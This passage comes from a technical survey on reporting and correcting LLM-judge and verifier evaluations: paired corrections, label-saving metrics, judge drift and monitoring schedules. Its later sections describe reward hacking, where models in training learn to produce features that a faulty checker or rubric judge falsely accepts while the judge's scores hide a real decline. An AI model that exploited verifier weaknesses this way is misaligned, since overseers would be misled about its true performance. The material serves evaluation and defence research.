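*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction can use labelled outputs from any system if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is good. Fiedler accepts this and agrees that a team can share labels in later evaluations once it has shown that the error rates match. Sharing could save a lot of labelling for a team that repeatedly compares the same few models with the same judge.

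It is hard to show that they match. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero, but warns that passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead over an equally good model.

J can be the same for two systems when the error rates differ. Suppose a judge has *a* = 10% and *r* = 20% on system A, and *a* = 20% and *r* = 10% on system B. It is more lenient towards B, but J is 0.7 for both. If 70% of each system's outputs are good, A scores 59% and B scores 69%, and a shared correction widens this false gap to 14 points. Fiedler's results for engineering questions resemble this case. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and it rejected a slightly smaller share of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's.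 The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. A team should therefore compare the systems on *a* and *r* separately.

Measuring the difference in *r* between two systems takes many labels. If a verifier rejects about 10% of good outputs, 200 good outputs from each system give the difference only to within about six points. With 70% of outputs good and few false accepts, a six-point difference in *r* would create a false gap of nearly five points between the corrected scores. For a single comparison, a team that has labels for both systems might as well use them to correct each system's score.

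### Labelling both systems on the same tasks

In a paired design, people label both systems' outputs on the same random sample of tasks. The team can then correct the gap directly instead of correcting two scores and subtracting:

estimated gap = human gap + λ × (verifier's gap on the other tasks − verifier's gap on the labelled tasks).

Suppose people label 200 tasks and find that system A leads by one point. By the verifier's scores, A leads by 8.5 points on those tasks and 7.0 on the others, so the labelled sample probably favours A slightly. With λ = 0.6, the correction is 0.6 × (8.5 − 7.0) = 0.9 points, which lowers the estimated lead from 1.0 to 0.1. The verifier's seven-point bias towards A doesn't affect the estimate, because it is in both of the verifier's leads and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

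Pairing also reduces chance variation, because a hard task tends to be hard for both systems. If each system is right 70% of the time and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the gap in human-labelled accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points when both systems are labelled on the same 200 tasks, compared with 4.6 points when each is labelled on a different 200.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* measured this effect on six sets of human-rated translations from the WMT conferences of 2022 to 2024. Using different passages for the two systems would have raised the variance of the human gap by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset, and a team would need proportionally more labels to compensate. When a metric was already being used to correct the gap, the increase was 11% to 167%.

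In the same study, 95% intervals computed without human labels from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. The paired correction raised this to close to 95%.

With very few labels, the correction can make a difference look more certain than it is. In simulations with no true difference and 20 labelled tasks, a standard test at the 5% level gave a false positive in 7% to 12% of trials. The test has to estimate λ and several variances from those 20 tasks. A permutation test kept the false-positive rate at about 5%. It repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen tasks to measure how large a gap chance could produce.

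### The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* rates metrics by the labels they save in such comparisons. For each passage, it takes the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. The squared correlation between these differences is roughly the share of labels saved, as with a single score. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the average of this squared correlation over all pairs of systems.

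| Translation data | Best metric | Labels it saves | Labels BLEU saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

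Even the best result is a modest saving of 18.6%, which makes 500 labels as informative as about 610 would otherwise be. The judges that led the 2026 translation task may save more.

A metric saves fewer human labels when comparing two systems on the same passages than when scoring one system. On the English–German data, MetricX had an average correlation of 0.54 with human scores within one system's translations, which would save roughly 29% of the labels for scoring that system. Part of that correlation comes from differences in difficulty between passages, which don't help when both systems translate the same passage, and the saving falls to 15.5%.

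As with ROUGE, a metric can rank whole systems well and still save few labels. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU's average scores for whole systems correlated at 0.94 with the human averages, yet BLEU would save only 1.6% of labels. To check the ratio, the researchers resampled the data and counted how many labels each metric saved. These counts correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99 across the six datasets.

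### Changing the judge's decision rule

The gap between two systems can also change because the judge applies a different definition of success. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 300 web tasks from AgentRewardBench that agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL had both attempted. A judge called Astra read the same records under two rules, deciding under the first whether the agent had probably succeeded and under the second whether the record supported success.

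| Judge's rule | Claude | Qwen | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably succeeded | 26.7% | 18.3% | 8.3 points |
| Record supports success | 14.5% | 13.2% | 1.3 points |

Both rules were applied to the same runs. Claude led under both, but most of its lead disappeared under the second, stricter rule. When the judge could also answer that the record didn't show whether a run had succeeded, it did so for 23% of Claude's runs and 13% of Qwen's. The stricter rule counts all of these as failures, so it lowers Claude's score more than Qwen's. Claude's lead also shrank in four other tests, with different judges or more screenshots, but by only 1.2 to 3.7 points, and in two of them the interval for the change included zero.

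Both rules are valid, since one estimates how often an agent succeeds and the other how often it leaves proof of success. The choice of reference matters just as much. Claude led by 10.7 points according to AgentRewardBench's human experts, but by only 0.7 points according to the benchmark's own rule-based checks. Any claim about how much better one agent is therefore has to state its definition of success.

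Missing evidence can hide a difference between two systems under both rules. One task was to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen's agent clicked the second item in the first row, while Claude's clicked the correct product. The record didn't show where the products were on the page, so the first rule accepted both runs and the second rejected both. When the researchers added the positions to the record, both rules accepted only Claude's run.

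Wang and colleagues also found that correcting two agents' scores separately can make the estimated gap between them less accurate. Measured against the benchmark's own checks, the judge's stricter scores were 6.5 points too low for Qwen and 5.8 too low for Claude, so the gap was off by only 0.7 points. After a separate correction for each agent, Qwen's score was 1.5 points too low and Claude's was 5.4 too high. Both scores were closer to the benchmark's, but the error in the gap grew to 6.9 points.

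They therefore recommend the paired correction. In repeated trials, they drew 50 of the 300 tasks, used the expert labels for both agents, and fitted λ on the same 50 pairs. Compared with using the 50 labelled pairs alone, the correction lowered the mean squared error by 17% to 37%, depending on the judge and rule. Labelling roughly 10 to 29 more pairs would have had the same effect. The 95% interval correctly showed Claude ahead in 48% to 62% of trials, up from 41%. Fifty pairs are therefore often too few to establish even a lead of 10.7 points, with or without a judge.

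### When a correction leaves the answer open

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compared two prompts instead of two systems, but the statistical problem is the same. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up message then either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or insisted that the subject was real and asked for a direct answer. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a language-model judge flagged answers that made unsupported claims.

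The scorer had an F1 of 0.92 across all six of the study's prompts, counting a flag as positive. Its false reject rate varied between prompts, from 2.6% to 33.3%. Each prompt had only 48 labelled answers, so this range could be partly due to chance, and a statistical test did not establish that the rates differed.

The scorer flagged unsupported claims 11.3 points more often after the insistent message than after the neutral one. Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each prompt separately, using that prompt's 48 labelled answers. The gap fell to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The original result had seemed certain, but the corrected one does not show whether the insistent message had any effect.

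Labelling the answers to both messages in the same 300 conversations gave a much clearer result, a gap of 7.0 points with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8, but took 600 labels instead of 96. These labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so they don't establish the true gap. Labels from a second model for the same answers gave a gap of 10.7 points, close to the scorer's original figure.

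The evidence of a scoring error is stronger for a milder message, which only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The gap between this message and the neutral one was 9.3 points according to the scorer, but 2.3 according to both labelling models. Crayton calculated an interval from −3.2 to +7.8 for the first labelling model's figure, so an apparently clear effect may not exist.

### Ranking many systems

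The same correction can extend from two systems to a full ranking. On Chatbot Arena, human votes alone often leave the order of the models unclear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model in mathematics could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

Such websites also choose which models to compare based on earlier votes, for example by testing close rivals more often. The researchers' method therefore gives more weight to votes on comparisons that were less likely to be chosen, as a team does with routed outputs. It also uses a judge's predictions to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their simulations, this cut the cost of a ranking by up to 53% at the same precision. They also prove that a website with an imperfect judge has to keep choosing some comparisons at random, however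 many judge verdicts it collects.

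## When the outputs change or are trained against the verifier

A verifier's error rates describe the outputs used to measure them, and can change when the outputs do. Suppose 90% of a system's bad outputs contain careless mistakes, of which the verifier accepts 1%, and the other 10% contain subtle mistakes, of which it accepts 11%. Its false accept rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If a newer model makes fewer careless mistakes, so that half of its bad outputs contain subtle ones, the false accept rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%, even though the verifier catches each kind of mistake as often as before.

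The false reject rate can rise too, as it did on the Open LLM Leaderboard for the Qwen model that left out the expected phrase. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people as the outputs change. The causes it lists include changes in user behavior and in an application's policies.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false accept rate was 32% for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. At 83%, J can't exceed 0.17, even if the judge accepts every correct solution. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so differences in the problems don't explain the gap.

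The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface-level mistakes. The stronger ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which produced a tidy solution with a wrong answer.

Harder problems mainly raised the false reject rate, from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems to 49.0% on the hardest, according to Gupta and Joshi. The judges often solved a problem themselves and compared the two solutions, so they rejected a correct answer when their own was wrong.

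The fall from 68% to 17% compares two models, so it doesn't show that a judge gets worse while one model trains. The judges also had no answer key. A tidy argument makes no difference to a checker that reads only the final answer. For checkers that use a reference, Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis.

### Random errors in training

Reinforcement learning gives a verifier's errors another way to matter. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and the verifier gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely. A good answer earns 1 − *r* on average and a bad one earns *a*, so the expected difference between them is

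(1 − *r*) − *a* = J.

If the errors are random, depending only on whether an answer is correct, a smaller J should slow learning without changing its direction. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. They tested the theory by randomly flipping unit-test verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

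| False accept rate | False reject rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The gain was almost proportional to J. It was 73% of the full gain at a J of 0.7 and averaged 31% at 0.3. When J was negative, bad programs received more reward than good ones and the model unlearned the task. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the slower ones would have caught up.

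At a J of 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects, but this may not hold in general. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best score of 0.886 with *a* = 50% and *r* = 15%, and 0.860 with the two rates swapped. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper does not conclude that either type of error is generally worse.

Some models tolerate random errors much less well than the theory predicts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Many training runs also penalize moving away from the original model. Training then settles at a point that depends on J, so extra steps may not recover the lost accuracy.

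Wrong answer keys do more lasting damage because they reward the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier experiments with supposedly all-wrong answer keys had mistakenly included correct answers. After they removed the correct answers, training on wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones.

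### Errors that a model can learn to produce

An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the output. A model can learn to avoid features that cause false rejects and to produce features that cause false accepts. If 2% of bad outputs have a feature that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier makes no other errors, its false accept rate is 2% and its J is 0.98. If training then spreads the feature to 90% of bad outputs, the false accept rate rises to 90%.

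In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an exact checker for arithmetic problems and trained two small models on its verdicts. False rejects only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. In that case, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

False accepts had worse effects. In one setting, the false accept rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 of the 500 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so no answer was above average and learning stalled. In other settings, accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi quote final accuracies of 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% in a run that stalled and 0.6% in one that collapsed.

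The outcome depended largely on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature and whether its outputs with that feature were more or less accurate than its others. Rewarding a feature common in good answers wasted much of the training, but the model learned to answer badly when the feature was common in bad ones.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. One checker accepted only a subset of the wrong answers that another accepted, so it started with a lower false accept rate, yet training on its verdicts gave worse results. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did better on a fixed test set but worse in training. J predicts the effect of random errors because their rates stay constant, but it can't do so for errors whose frequency the model changes.

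Selecting among outputs can have some of the same effects as training against the verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work in which picking the highest-scoring of several outputs inflated a judge's scores much as training did. A team that regenerates outputs until its verifier accepts one should therefore measure error rates on the outputs it keeps.

### Measurements during training

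The arithmetic experiments used errors designed by the researchers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the errors that ordinary judges made while Qwen2.5-7B was being trained to answer medical and scientific questions. The training judge marked each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that all three stronger models on a reference panel rejected.

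| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages are not false accept rates, and they could rise partly because a model that has stopped improving gets few new credits that it deserves. However, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also declined on a separate medical benchmark, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. The scores GPT-4o-mini assigned kept rising until the end or close to it, so they did not reveal the decline.

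The panel consisted of AI models, which agree with human graders only about as well as the graders agree with each other. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less accurate and less concise.

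Zhang's main experiment is a counterexample. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. Some runs rewarded the model for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others for passing about 100 stricter ones. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points, and the true difference was unlikely to be more than 0.75. False accepts were as common in the first training steps as later, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training.

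One possible reason is that a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless on the next task. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) makes a related argument about models that grade themselves. A habit that changes all answers in the same way is rewarded on every problem, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem. Zhang's models were small and trained for only 400 steps in the main runs, so larger models might still find something that works across tasks.

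Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later produce false accepts (a rank correlation of 0.80). A small sample drawn before training can therefore show where a verifier is weak, but not whether training will exploit the weakness.

### Trusted checks on part of the training

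When correct answers are hard to obtain, a model can train on its own majority answer to each problem, earning a reward for each response that matches it. This works at first, partly because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong majority, so it still correctly earns no reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. In another, the share of correct rewards later fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

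Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems could prevent the collapse. This failed when they chose the problems at random, but largely worked when they chose the ones where the majority answer distorted training the most. Finding those problems, however, required the correct answers to all the problems.

CARE, the researchers' practical method, therefore predicts which problems to choose. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the model trains on the majority answers rated most likely to be right. A second classifier estimates how much a correct answer would change the training signal for each remaining problem. CARE obtains answers for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the rest. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

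| Correct answers used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen with full knowledge | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the difference between training with no correct answers and training with all of them. Part of this gain came from discarding doubtful majority answers, all of which the other two 20% methods kept in their training data. Random selection also did better when the researchers left those answers out, and on the smallest model, even selection with full knowledge gave no benefit while they remained. Choosing which problems to get correct answers for also helped, since CARE did worse when it picked at random from the doubtful problems.

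Egashira and colleagues instead used the exact checker at regular intervals. When they used it in one step out of ten, runs that would have stalled improved slowly, but runs that would have collapsed still did so later. Using it in every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, however, the faulty checker's false accept rate still rose to 100%. The model had learned to satisfy both checkers by giving correct answers that also had the rewarded feature. Because the faulty checker accepted everything, it provided no further training signal, and all further improvement came from the exact one. A team in this position would have a good model but could no longer use the faulty checker to score it.

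The evidence for such remedies is still narrow. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against learnable false accepts during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### How often to label a new sample

Even teams that don't train on a verifier's verdicts need to notice when its error rates change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends remeasuring those rates whenever the subject matter, rubric, response format or model generation changes, and having people review a continuing sample in between.

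Suppose a verifier's false accept rate is known to be 2%, and the team wants to notice a rise to 6%. If people find 130 bad outputs in a new random sample, the verifier would accept 2.6 of them on average at the old rate and 7.8 at the new one. The team could raise an alarm if the verifier accepted six or more. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of an alarm is 4.7% at the old rate and 80% at the new one.

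The 130 are all bad outputs, so people have to label about 1,300 random outputs to find them if 10% of outputs are bad, and about 6,500 if 2% are bad. Checking suspicious outputs more often can reduce the number of labels needed, if the team weights the labels correctly. If the original 2% is an estimate from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 300 bad outputs.

Repeating the check every month makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 4.7% chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 44%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that the common method of repeating a 5% significance test after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of simulations in which nothing had changed.

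A simple solution is to label a second sample of the same size after an alarm and act only if it also contains six or more false accepts. The chance of acting on a false alarm is then below 3% a year, and the extra labelling is rarely needed. If the rate rises to 6%, the team has a 64% chance of confirming it in the first month and 87% within two months.

Training can change the verifier's error rates within hours, but large changes take few labels to detect. If a verifier that used to accept 2% of bad outputs now accepts two or more out of ten, its rate has almost certainly risen, because this would happen only 1.6% of the time at the old rate. At a rate of 50%, it would happen 99% of the time. Labeling a small sample from every saved version of the model is therefore more useful than labeling one large sample at the end.

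The judge can change too, for example when its provider updates the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning the judge on a fixed set of labelled items after every change of version or settings, and at regular intervals such as every quarter, which needs no new human labels. In Li's tests, a method that repeatedly did this detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs. But a fixed set can't reveal that new outputs have started to fool an unchanged judge, so a team also needs newly labelled outputs.

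### What a report on a verifier should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items for studies that train on a verifier's verdicts. Most of them apply to any verifier, and earlier sections suggest a few more:

- **The verifier:** its version, prompt or rules, threshold, and method of extracting answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises storing the version and threshold with every human sample, so that people can later trace a change in the error rates to its cause.
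- **The outputs:** which system produced them, on what tasks and when, and what share were bad.
- **The human labels:** how many there were, how the team chose the outputs, who labelled them, how often the annotators agreed, and whether they had seen the verdicts.
- **The errors:** *a* and *r* separately, with intervals, and the number of outputs that received no verdict. The report should also state whether the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of output, and how the verifier did on outputs designed to fool it.
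- **Any training on the verdicts:** both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end, and a trusted score next to the training reward. Results should cover several runs and include the final model as well as the best one. Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 with random labels at its best point, which gives no hint that the run later collapsed.
- **The next check:** the date of the last human sample and the changes that would require a new one.
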